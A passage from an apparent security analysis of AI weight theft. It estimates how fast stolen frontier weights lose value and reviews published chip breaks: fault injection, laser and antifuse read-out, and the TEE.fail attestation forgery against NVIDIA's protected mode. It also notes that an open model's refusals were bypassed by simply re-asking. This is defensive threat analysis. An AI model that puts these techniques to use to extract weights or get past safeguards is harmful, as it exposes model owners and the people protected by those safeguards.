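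The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of them has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which trailed by five months on the short tasks, did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best hacking model even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer such networks, and they have no active defenders. Still, a real theft or sabotage operation is more like the long attacks than the short tasks.

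AISI's internal tests in 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so by July 2026 the gap seemed to be closing. Then in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills. The two groups use different tests, so this may not be a reversal. But AISI had noted that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

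The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found open models 5.7 months behind the frontier, which falls between the other two measurements. Lyptus rated each model by how long a human would need for the hardest hacking tasks the model can usually complete.

### Why a lag is not yet a half-life

A lag counted from public release understates a thief's advantage, because developers finish training a model well before they sell it and a thief could take the weights in between. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI had completed GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding these delays of four to seven months to a seven-month lag puts a thief 11 to 14 months ahead of the free models. Developers may also keep their strongest models to themselves, for safety or commercial reasons,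 and Epoch warns that its index cannot include models that nobody outside the developer has tested.

The lag also depends on some companies continuing to give their weights away. In Epoch's data, the leading open-weight models of early 2026 came from a handful of Chinese developers. Meta, which used to publish its Llama models, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an interface. Alibaba has done the same with some of its larger Qwen models. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek did so too, the free alternatives would stop improving and stolen weights would keep their advantage for much longer. Open-weight developers also learn from closed models, in part by training on their answers, so stopping that copying could also lengthen the lag.

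The average lag of open-weight models doesn't show how long any one dangerous skill will remain rare. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a gap that would be hard to predict from a general index. The skill that most worries a model's owner may be one that no open-weight developer is trying to reproduce, or one that few people test.

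There is a mathematical difference as well. A half-life describes a steady decline, but for a thief who wants to do something that free models cannot do, the value hardly declines at all until a free model can do it. Then it falls almost to zero. The decline becomes smooth only because nobody knows the date in advance. If the chance of a match is the same every month and the average wait is L months, the expected value falls with a half-life of:

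h = L × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × L

An average wait of seven months therefore gives a half-life of a little under five months. Real waits are less random than the formula assumes. A free model rarely matches a new frontier model in its first few weeks, so the weights keep more of their value in the early months than the formula implies, and less in the later ones. This means the owner loses more if a lock fails early than the formula would suggest.

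### What the weights are worth to different thieves

#### Selling access

Stolen weights lose value quickly for a thief who wants to sell cheap access, because the thief has to compete with every other model on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average during the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era that Cloutier and colleagues studied. GPT-4, from that first era, still holds the record for the longest stay at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

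Customers switch to newer models quickly. GitHub (2026) dropped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from its coding assistant on September 1, 2026, less than seven months after each came out. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on October 13 and released a successor four weeks later. It will send all requests for Argon to the successor from December 15, nine weeks after Argon's release.

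Competition from free open-weight models also lowers the price a thief could charge. AISI compared what two models cost on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. A thief selling access to a stolen Opus 4.5 would have had to evade the police while competing with a model about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5's official price.

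#### Causing harm

A stolen model can still cause the same harm as it ages, but the theft adds less over time to what a criminal could do without it. Once an equally capable model is free to download, a criminal has no reason to steal one.

Free models are already quite capable. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Open-weight models also have few safeguards, so criminals have little need to steal weights to avoid them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers only had to ask again a few times. Running a stolen frontier model can also require a rack of accelerators, but Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, so a gang could then do much of the same work on a home computer.

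AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. A theft shortens that time. If free models need seven months to catch up and a thief opens the lock after three, defenders lose the last four months against that thief. If the lock holds for eight, they lose nothing. This reasoning works for software, where defenders can fix the flaws, but less well for harms with no quick repair, such as help with a biological weapon, because time alone does not make the target safer.

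#### Getting ahead of a rival state

For a state with its own AI industry, the value of stolen weights depends on how much better they are than its own best models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A theft on release day could close that gap at once, but the stolen model's advantage over domestic ones would shrink as the state's own developers caught up.

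A state that steals a model's weights may need to use them for only a few months. It could use the model to break into foreign networks before defenders have prepared, and could keep that access for years. It could also use the model for AI research that improves its own next model, which would retain part of the stolen model's value after the stolen one is out of date.

A state can also get more out of old weights than a gang can, because it has more computing power. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of the hacking tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. Stolen weights that look outdated on an ordinary benchmark may still be useful to someone with enough computing power to run them longer on each task.

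An intelligence service can also study a readable copy of the weights to find inputs that make the model misbehave, then try those inputs on the companies and government offices that still rely on it. When the developer withdraws the model matters more for this use than for any other, and developers usually keep a model in service for more than a year.

#### Learning how the model works

The weights also reveal some of the developer's design choices, such as how many layers the model has and how it divides work among its parts. A competitor can run experiments on the weights that it could not run through a paid interface. But the weights do not include the training data or the full training method, so the competitor would still have much to work out.

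These secrets lose their value when other developers discover the same things or the field adopts a new design. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others reverse-engineer it. Free models took 5 to 17 months to match the first model of each era, which gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

### A range of half-lives

The half-lives below are judgements. The range for commercial use is based on the assumption that weights lose half their value when the developer releases something better. For uses that depend on someone else catching up, the range is the observed wait multiplied by 0.69, as in the formula above. Those waits are 6 to 10 months for ordinary misuse, 4 to 14 months for a rival state and 5 to 17 months for design secrets. The range for rare skills starts from the 14 months that DeepSeek-V2 needed to match GPT-4,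 and the range for attacks on the model's users is a guess based on service lives of one to two years.

| What the thief wants | What ends the advantage | Half-life (judgement) | Time until a quarter of the value is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| To sell access | Better or cheaper models on the market | 2 to 5 months | 4 to 10 months |
| To cause harm that free models will soon make possible | An open-weight match | 4 to 7 months | 8 to 14 months |
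| To cause harm with a skill that free models lack for long | An open-weight match, if one ever comes | 10 months or more | 20 months or more |
| To overtake a rival state | The thief's own models catching up | 3 to 10 months | 6 to 20 months |
| To attack the model's users | Customers moving to another model | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |
| To learn the design | Rediscovery by other developers | 3 to 12 months | 6 to 24 months |

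The ranges start at public release. A thief who takes the weights months earlier, or steals a model the developer never releases, could keep the advantage longer.

A thief may also want several of these things at once, in which case the model's total value does not decay with a single half-life. Suppose that half of a model's value to a state has a half-life of three months and the other half has one of 12 months. After a year, 28% of the value is left, close to the 25% that a single six-month half-life would give. After two years, about 13% is left, twice the 6% that a six-month half-life would give, and nearly all of it comes from the half that decays more slowly.

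## What has it cost, and how long has it taken, to break other locked chips?

Stolen weights take between four months and two years to fall to a quarter of their value, or longer if the thief wants a skill that free models lack, so a lock has to hold for about that long. Manufacturers were trying to keep secrets inside other kinds of chip well before accelerators had a protected mode. Researchers have broken a number of those chips and published their methods, in some cases with the hours spent and the estimated cost.

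The time taken to break a chip can be measured as calendar time, from the day the chip goes on sale until someone publicly breaks it, or as working time, which is how long the attackers spent breaking it. A chip that takes a skilled person two years to break will last twelve years if nobody starts serious work on it until ten years after its release.

### Three ways to get at the secret

When a locked chip starts up, it runs a series of checks, such as verifying that the software it is about to load carries the manufacturer's signature. In a fault injection attack, the attacker disrupts one of these checks by briefly dropping the supply voltage, sending an electromagnetic pulse from a small coil held over the chip, or firing a laser at its circuits. Most attempts fail, so the attacker restarts the chip and tries again, often thousands of times. Once an attempt succeeds, the attacker can usually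 run any software on the chip, and that software may be able to read the keys or decrypt whatever they protect.

Optical probing lets an attacker observe a chip's calculations without changing them. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, and manufacturers mount many modern chips face down, which leaves the back of the silicon accessible. The attacker shines a beam through the back and measures the reflection, which changes as a transistor switches on and off. By aiming the beam at the right spot, the attacker can read decrypted data as it passes. In a related technique, thermal laser stimulation, the attacker warms memory cells one at a time and measures tiny changes in the current the memory draws. The pattern of these changes depends on whether a cell holds a 1 or a 0.

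An attacker can also read the key directly from the memory that stores it, using the instruments chipmakers use to diagnose defective chips. The attacker usually removes the package, polishes away the upper layers and scans the exposed memory with a beam of charged particles. Programmed cells look different from blank ones in the scan. The process destroys the chip, which doesn't matter if the attacker only needs the key.

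Attacks that tap the wires between a server's processor and its memory are different again, because they don't touch the inside of the chip.

### Twelve years for a games console

Microsoft began selling the Xbox One in November 2013. Over the next decade, people repeatedly tried and failed to break its protections, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public break at a conference in early 2026.

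Microsoft had designed the console so that most breaks would be temporary. According to the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), each layer of software had its own protection and the keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not open the next. The exception was the boot ROM, the first program the chip runs, which is built permanently into the silicon of a custom AMD processor. Microsoft kept this program small, at about 19 kilobytes of executable code. It also disabled the debugging connections and added random delays to make faults hard to time, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

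Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One boot ROM needed two voltage faults in the same start-up. Each fault worked about 1% of the time, so the pair worked about once in 10,000 attempts, and finding the right timing took millions of trial runs. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Gaasedelen could not see what the chip was doing and had to develop new tools to observe it. The attack opens every level of the console's software and lets an attacker decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft cannot fix the flaw on consoles already sold.

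Reports of the break don't say how many hours Gaasedelen spent or what the equipment cost. A rough guess based on them is that an attacker who already knows the right timing would need a little under three hours on average to repeat it, assuming each attempt takes one second.

The method works only on the original 2013 Xbox One. KitGuru reports that the later One S and One X and the current consoles are unaffected. A thief who had spent years on the first chip would therefore have had to repeat at least some of the research for its successors.

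### Chips that decrypt their own designs

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer can rearrange by loading a configuration file. The file is usually stored in an ordinary memory chip beside the FPGA, where anyone who opens the device can copy it. Because the file may contain a valuable design, manufacturers let customers encrypt it. The FPGA decrypts the file internally, using a key that customers load and that nobody is supposed to be able to read back.

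This closely resembles the arrangement for locked weights, where a thief can get an encrypted copy fairly easily but the key and the readable version exist only inside the chip. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021) puts the lifespan of FPGAs at decades and lists aerospace, finance and the military among their users.

Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, attacked a 28-nanometre (nm) FPGA from Xilinx, the company with about half the market. The figure labels the chip's manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means a newer process with finer circuits. The team probed the chip from behind and read the design after the FPGA had decrypted it, rather than looking for the key. Analysing the chip optically and identifying the parts that mattered for security took less than 10 working days. The chip needed no preparation,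 and a resolution of about 1,000 nm was enough, although the circuits were much finer. Ender and colleagues note that the method requires expensive optical equipment.

In its next generation of FPGAs, made at 20 nm, Xilinx added defences against attacks that need many measurements, including one that counts restarts and can erase the key if there are too many. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues got round these defences by attacking while the FPGA was switched off, when a small battery powered the key memory but not the defences. Developing the attack took about seven hours, after which extracting a key took less than 15 minutes. The team tested the attack on seven keys and recovered all of them in full.

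The team estimated that renting its equipment costs $300 an hour, including an operator. At that rate, the first break costs $2,100 and each repeat costs $75. If everything takes twice as long as measured, those figures rise to $4,200 and $150. An attacker who couldn't rent would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a specialised microscope, or tens of thousands for a slower home-made version.

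An outsider would probably need much more than seven hours. The researchers used tracking software on the laboratory computer to measure how long an attacker would have to rent the instrument. The seven hours exclude the time spent studying the chip's documentation and writing the program that reads the key from the images. Four of the five researchers had also carried out the optical attack on the 28 nm chip a year earlier.

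Their measurements also explain why finer circuits had not helped. Ordinary memory cells at 20 nm are about 0.3 micrometres across, but those holding the key were about 3 micrometres, probably because Xilinx wanted them to be reliable and use little battery power. If key cells shrink in proportion to the rest of the chip, Lohrke and colleagues expect the attack to work down to 5 nm with a better lens. This is a projection, and they add that newer types of transistor may respond differently to the laser.

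Xilinx lets customers store the key in scrambled form, which would have limited the damage. The FPGA unscrambles the key with a second secret shared by the whole chip family. A thief who reads the scrambled key can't decrypt the design, but can load the scrambled key and the encrypted design onto another FPGA of the same family and run the design there. Under a similar scheme for AI, a thief could run a stolen model only on one make of accelerator. The model would still be valuable to anyone able to buy that accelerator, and the restriction would last only until somebody extracted the family secret.

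#### The flaw that needed no laboratory

Ender and colleagues then found a much cheaper attack on the 28 nm family. An attacker could alter the encrypted file so that the FPGA decrypted it piece by piece and left each piece where anyone could read it. The attacker needed only access to the connection through which the FPGA loads its configuration, which in some products could be reached over a network. Decrypting a complete design took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

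The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx on September 24, 2019. The company confirmed it the next day and said that fixing it would require changing the silicon. The affected chip family brought in about 35% of Xilinx's revenue at the time. The 20 nm generation did not have the flaw.

Two years earlier, Tajik and colleagues had attacked this chip family with optical laboratory equipment, and the same flaw was already there. A published cost is therefore what one team paid for the method it knew, and a cheaper method may already exist.

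This flaw would be less useful against a large model, because the attacker gets the decrypted file slowly and never gets the key. If the FPGA design was about seven megabytes, one chip working at the same speed would need about 60 years to decrypt a terabyte of weights. An attacker would need a much faster flaw of this kind, a very large number of chips, or a way to get the key.

### A chip whose maker invited attacks

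In August 2024, the computer maker Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller, which is a simple processor for appliances and other devices. It had random delays, circuits to detect voltage faults, and a helper processor that repeated important checks. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month.

Nobody claimed the prize, so Raspberry Pi doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries, and Hextree, a security firm it had hired, found a fifth attack. All five attacks needed physical access to the chip. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes them and says the company paid the full prize for each of the four entries, or $80,000 in total.

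Four of the attacks used faults. Aedan Cullen disturbed the power supply of the permanent memory during start-up, which re-enabled debugging functions that the owner had permanently disabled. Marius Muench used a voltage fault to make the chip run unapproved software, and called the challenge "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the detectors sit at particular places on the chip, so a pulse aimed elsewhere could go undetected.

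Kévin Courdesses, an independent researcher, used a laser to get past the signature check with a single fault. His *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025) describes building the whole laser system for the challenge. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) includes it in a new group of laser systems that cost less than €1,000. A commercial laser station costs up to $150,000, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reported that two researchers planned to publish a design that anyone could build for about $500.

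Raspberry Pi overestimated its chip's security, even though it knew the chip better than any attacker did. Afterwards it lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to cause several faults in one run, and how much a laser attack costs.

#### Reading the memory itself

In the remaining entry, five researchers at the security company IOActive read the secret directly from the chip's memory. The RP2350, made at 40 nm, stores keys in antifuses, each of which holds one bit. Programming an antifuse punches a hole through a layer of insulation about a nanometre thick. The hole is too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope. One supplier had claimed that reading such a memory by physical attack was "virtually impossible".

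A slow way to extract the key was to cut out each bit and photograph it with a more powerful microscope. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial laboratory quoted the team a little over $3,000 per sample, and puts the cost of reading a 256-bit key this way at more than half a million dollars.

The team found that programmed and blank antifuses look different under an ion beam, so it could read thousands of them from a handful of images. Working out where each bit was stored took two test chips and about three days in the laboratory. Each later target would need a day of preparation and a few hours with the instrument. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but a university may rent it out for about $200 an hour, or $400 with an operator. Assuming five hours of use, renting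 it with an operator would cost $2,000, about 1/250 of the cost of the old method, not counting the day of preparation.

The attack reads antifuses in pairs and shows only whether at least one of the two is programmed. It recovers the whole key when the partner cells are all blank, which Zonenberg and colleagues expect to be common. An owner can defend the key by storing the opposite value in each partner cell, so that every pair looks the same. The researchers think further work will probably defeat that defence too.

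IOActive gave Raspberry Pi the full details in September 2024, about a month after the chip went on sale. Suppliers had already been selling antifuses as high-security memory for years. The time taken to break the chip therefore depends on whether one counts from its launch or from the arrival of the antifuse technology inside it.

#### What the repairs bought

Raspberry Pi fixed the four fault attacks in later revisions of the chip, but not the antifuse read-out. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug*, published on September 18, 2026, reports another laser attack, which recovered a secret from the newest revision, A4. Ledger Donjon is the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. The lab had to partly destroy the chip's packaging and use about $250,000 of equipment.

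Judging by the published laser attacks, the repairs raised the price of equipment from under €1,000 to about $250,000. The real increase may be smaller, because a laboratory that already owns expensive instruments has little reason to test whether cheap ones would also work.

### Three months for a 4 nm phone chip

Ledger's laboratory also tested whether fault injection still works on the most advanced manufacturing processes, using the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a 4 nm processor found in many Android phones. Two engineers, with help from a third, started in February 2025 and had complete control of the chip by early May, according to Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025). They used electromagnetic pulses and tools that the laboratory had designed over several years and published for anyone to copy.

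The engineers wanted to read the chip's boot program one block at a time, but one of their faults happened to make the chip output the entire program, along with the contents of the chip's working memory. They used this to plan the rest of the attack. Without that luck they might have needed much longer, which is one reason nobody can precisely predict how long a first break will take.

Repeating the attack successfully takes between 2 and 17 minutes on average, because between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeed and the equipment can make about one attempt a second.

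MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope because it had designed the chip for consumer products, not for finance or hardware security modules. That is a fair reason not to treat three months as typical of a chip with serious physical protection. Ledger also has a commercial interest in showing that phones are unsafe for storing cryptocurrency. Still, the result shows that a 4 nm process does not by itself protect a chip against faults.

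After taking control of the chip, the engineers studied how phones built on it encrypt their data. In March 2026, Ledger demonstrated an attack on a phone connected to a laptop by a USB cable. The attack broke the phone's basic security within 45 seconds, then recovered the PIN and decrypted the storage (Mitchell, 2026, *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto*). About 13 months of research had reduced the equipment needed from a hardware laboratory to a laptop.

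### An estimate for copying a whole chip

In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li (2025) proposes building a model's weights permanently into a chip's wiring. Li estimates a much higher cost for extracting them than in most of these cases. At 28 nm, a thief would need three to six months and either $500,000 to $2 million of equipment or a laboratory at $5,000 to $10,000 a day.

Li based these estimates on a 2011 review of reverse engineering and did not try to extract weights from a real chip. They are hard to reconcile with the $50,000 that Li gives elsewhere in the paper as the barrier to theft. That sum would rent a laboratory for only five to ten days. Renting one every day for three months at $5,000 a day would cost about $450,000, and for six months at $10,000 a day about $1.8 million.

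The thief in Li's scenario has to recover the wiring of an entire chip, because the wiring holds the weights. The secret in a hardware lock is only a few hundred bits long, and an attacker has to understand only the part of the chip that handles it. This is why Tajik and colleagues spent under 10 working days on a chip of the same generation. Li's figures are more useful as a guide to what a thief might pay if all easier attacks had failed.

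### The cases side by side

The attackers reported the figures in the table themselves, with two exceptions. The prices of rented or home-built equipment include some estimates, and every figure in Li's row is an estimate.

| Chip | Attack | Time on the market before the public break | Working time, first break | Repeat break | Equipment or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One, original model | Two voltage faults, by Gaasedelen | About 12 years | Not reported | About 10,000 attempts | Custom tools, cost not reported |
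| Xilinx FPGA, 28 nm | Optical probing, by a Berlin university team | Not reported | Under 10 working days | Not reported | Expensive optical instruments |
| Xilinx FPGA, 28 nm | Design flaw, by Ender and colleagues | At least 2 years | Not reported | 3 hours 42 minutes | No laboratory |
| Xilinx FPGA, 20 nm | Thermal laser stimulation, by the Berlin team | Not reported | 7 hours of instrument time | Under 15 minutes | Rental: $2,100 at first, then $75 per key |
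| RP2350, 40 nm, first version | Voltage and laser faults, by contest entrants | Under 5 months | Several months (Muench) | Not reported | Under €1,000 for the laser system |
| RP2350, 40 nm | Antifuse read-out, by IOActive | About 1 month | About 3 days to map the memory | 1 day plus a few hours | Rental: $200 to $400 an hour |
| RP2350, revision A4 | Laser faults, by Ledger | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | About $250,000 |
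| Dimensity 7300, 4 nm | Electromagnetic faults, by Ledger | Not reported | About 3 months | 2 to 17 minutes | Openly published tools |
| Any 28 nm chip (Li's estimate) | Reverse engineering of the whole chip | Does not apply | 3 to 6 months | Not estimated | $0.5 million to $2 million |

### Whose attacks never get published

People who fail to break a chip seldom write about it, so the published record leaves out many locks that held. Raspberry Pi, unusually, announced a failure as it happened. In July 2025 it offered another $20,000, this time for extracting a key from the RP2350 by measuring its power use while it decrypts. Almost six months later nobody had won, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. The company then made the task easier by removing one of the main defences, and extended the deadline to October 31, 2026.

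Even this failure is hard to interpret, because the prize was only $20,000. One reader commented that this was too low to attract people with the necessary skill, and it is very little compared with what a state might spend to get frontier weights.

Researchers also choose targets they have a good chance of breaking. IOActive wanted a chip that was cheap, easy to buy and free of confidentiality agreements, with a large memory that the team could program. These conditions ruled out most FPGAs and many smartcard chips, which include some of the best-protected chips on sale. The published breaks therefore make locked chips as a whole look weaker than they are.

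Thieves have good reason to hide a successful break, and these secret successes distort the record the other way. The flaw that Ender and colleagues reported had already been in products around the world for years, and outsiders cannot know whether someone else found it first.

The Xbox One's twelve years are especially hard to interpret. We don't know how many people tried to break the console, or for how long, so we can't tell how much of that time was due to good design and how much to lack of interest. KitGuru reports that Gaasedelen was motivated by the technical challenge and by keeping old consoles repairable, not by piracy. The reward for breaking a games console is small next to the millions or billions of dollars that RAND's state attackers can spend on an operation, so the console probably lasted partly because few skilled people had a strong reason to work on it. But the failed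 attempts that TweakTown mentions, and the two improbable faults that Gaasedelen needed, suggest that Microsoft's design was also a large part of the reason.

The published working times leave out what the attackers had learned and built before they started. A gang without a hardware specialist could not reproduce the seven hours of work done in Berlin by renting the same microscope for seven hours. A state laboratory that has attacked chips for decades might match or beat those times.

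### What the cases support

The most consistent finding is that repeating an attack is fast. Reported times range from minutes to about a day and a half. The earlier example of a chip that is broken after 30 months assumed that each repeat would take another month, which is far longer than the work on the chip itself takes. The thief may still need weeks to get a suitable chip and the encrypted copy, but that delay depends more on guards and network security than on the lock.

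First breaks varied much more. Reported working times range from seven hours at the instrument to several months, for individuals or small teams who could buy as many chips as they liked. None is close to 30 months, except possibly Gaasedelen's. If a first break took three months from launch and the lock then opened at once, a model installed on launch day whose value halves every six months would still have 71% of its value.

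A chip's manufacturing generation was a poor guide to how hard it was to break. Ledger needed about three months for a 4 nm chip with little physical protection, Muench needed several months for a 40 nm chip with a good deal of protection, and the Berlin team spent less time on the 20 nm FPGA than on the 28 nm one. The difficulty seems to depend more on whether the designers expected physical attacks and whether they left an easier way in. Very small circuits are therefore weak evidence that a chip is safe.

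Costs tended to fall as people found new methods. The cost of reading an antifuse key fell from over half a million dollars to a few thousand, and the 28 nm FPGA, which first took an optical laboratory to break, could later be broken with a cable. The RP2350 became more expensive to break after it was repaired, but the repair required new silicon.

Nearly every chip in the table is there because somebody broke it, so the table can't show what share of locks survive a determined attack, or for how long. The average of these times is therefore not a sound forecast for accelerators. The table does show that small teams have taken secrets from chips within months, including chips with defences against the attacks they used. A claim that a lock will hold for two years needs direct evidence, such as a long, well-funded attack on the chip that failed.

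## How much harder is a data-centre AI accelerator to break?

No one appears to have publicly reported extracting a device key, or a protected model's weights, from a data-centre accelerator. This is weak evidence that the chips are hard to break, because few researchers can afford to destroy them. Accelerators differ from consoles and microcontrollers in ways that should make an attack more expensive. But an accelerator works inside a server, and in October 2025 university researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to bypass NVIDIA's protection by attacking the server's main processor instead.

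### What raises the cost

Memory is probably the biggest obstacle. In an ordinary computer, the memory chips sit outside the processor, and an attacker can tap the wires between them. A data-centre accelerator has its memory inside the same package as the processor, connected by thousands of microscopic links. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that reaching those links means opening a dense, multi-layer package, with a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon.

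The H100's hardware controls who can access the memory but does not encrypt its contents, according to elsiejang1. An attacker who gained access to the memory could therefore read the weights without any key.

The package protects the weights better than it protects the device key. The weights are lost from memory when the chip loses power, so an attacker has to open the package while keeping the chip running. The device key is stored in fuses, which keep it without power. Only one small security processor inside the GPU can read those fuses electronically, but an attacker might be able to read them with a microscope instead. IOActive read the RP2350's antifuses from a chip it had destroyed. Nobody has published a similar attempt on an accelerator's fuses, so how well they would resist one is unknown.

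Accelerators are also expensive to destroy. NVIDIA publishes no list price, but at an assumed $40,000 each, destroying 25 would cost $1 million. That is the entire budget of an attacker in RAND's OC3 class and a tenth of the budget of a standard state operation (OC4). The RP2350, by comparison, costs about a dollar. Price matters less for fault injection, which usually leaves the chip working, and a team can save money by practising opening packages on faulty accelerators.

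Scarce documentation slows attackers too. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tried to find out how the H100's protected mode works. Some of the chip's internal security processors appeared only as boxes in NVIDIA's diagrams. NVIDIA's patents and one of its conference talks were inconsistent about which processor handles attestation. Most of the firmware is closed.

The team still reconstructed much of the design, partly by recording the messages that NVIDIA's open-source driver exchanges with the chip, and reported several security findings to NVIDIA. The H100's known weaknesses include timing patterns that could leak information and some control data that travels unencrypted, but both fall far short of exposing the weights. A state that steals NVIDIA's internal documents can skip most of this research.

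### What adds little

Advanced manufacturing probably doesn't make data-centre accelerators much harder to break. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are made with roughly the same generation of process as the 4 nm phone chip that Ledger broke.

Heat complicates a fault attack but is unlikely to stop one. When NVIDIA tested its Blackwell Ultra chips in protected mode, it set a limit of 1,100 watts per GPU, and a chip drawing that much power needs a large cooler pressed against it. An attacker who removes the cooler to aim a laser or an electromagnetic pulse can't run the chip at full load. But the checks most worth disrupting take place at start-up, before the heavy work begins.

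In protected mode, NVIDIA also switches off the debugging port and the performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the chip is doing. Microcontrollers have similar defences, but a fault was enough to turn the RP2350's debugging functions back on.

Attackers can sometimes disturb a GPU's memory with software alone. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *BlockJack* (2026) lists three projects that used such flips to corrupt a GPU's page tables, which control what each program can reach in memory, and a fourth that succeeded on a GPU with error correction. This research began with GDDR6, a graphics-card memory that sits outside the GPU's package. In NVIDIA's protected mode, each GPU also belongs to one customer at a time, so an attacker's program would not normally share memory with the model. Rowhammer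 is therefore a reason to be cautious about relying on access control, more than a ready way to steal weights.

### A cheap way round the accelerator

NVIDIA's protected mode also depends on the server's processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the server needs an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD processor with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). These are the processor makers' own trusted execution environments, and each protects a whole virtual machine, the self-contained system that runs a customer's software.

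The protected virtual machine sets up the GPU, checks its attestation and holds the keys that encrypt traffic between the two chips. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into it also effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

The server processor's memory sits in modules that plug into the main board. The processor encrypts the data it writes to them, but more weakly than Intel's earlier technology for PCs did. Intel gave up some protections to encrypt up to one terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. On current servers, writing the same data to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result. An eavesdropper can't decrypt it directly, but can recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret.

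In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The TEE.fail team built theirs from second-hand electronics for under $1,000, and it was the first to work with DDR5, the current type of server memory.

The team recovered a secret signing key by watching an Intel server sign a single attestation statement. The server was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust rating. The team then extracted the key that the processor uses to authenticate all its attestation statements. An attacker with that key can certify any computer, running any software, as a genuine protected Intel machine.

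*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes. It adds that a statement the team forged with nonsensical software fingerprints still passed verification at the top rating.

Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server chips, about a year after AMD launched them. AMD had added a feature to these chips that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it does not hide that memory from a device connected to the memory wires.

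#### Passing NVIDIA's checks without protection

A service that checks a protected AI server needs two statements, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's statement and passed on a genuine GPU statement from a different computer. They tested this on applications that use dstack, a software kit from Phala Network. A tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

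The same trick could give a thief the key to locked weights. If the owner's key service sends that key to any machine that presents two valid statements, the thief could receive it on an unprotected machine and decrypt a stolen file there. The researchers did not try this on a frontier developer, whose key service may make further checks.

Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million. All the machines that validate its transactions share one master key. They took a private key from the protected memory of one machine, which was enough to obtain the master key for the whole network. A file key that opens every copy of a model would be exposed in the same way.

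The attack requires physical access to a server, to attach the device, and control of its operating system, which the team had to modify. If the key service accepts any genuine processor, a thief can easily meet both conditions by buying a server and working on it at home. This is much harder if the service accepts only particular processors in a guarded building. After the researchers disclosed the attack, several blockchain projects began introducing checks on location or on individual processors.

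TEE.fail matters because it suggests that a thief may not have to break the accelerator itself. It is not evidence that the accelerator is easy to break, because Chuang and colleagues did not read the GPU's own memory or extract NVIDIA's device key.

#### Related attacks on server processors

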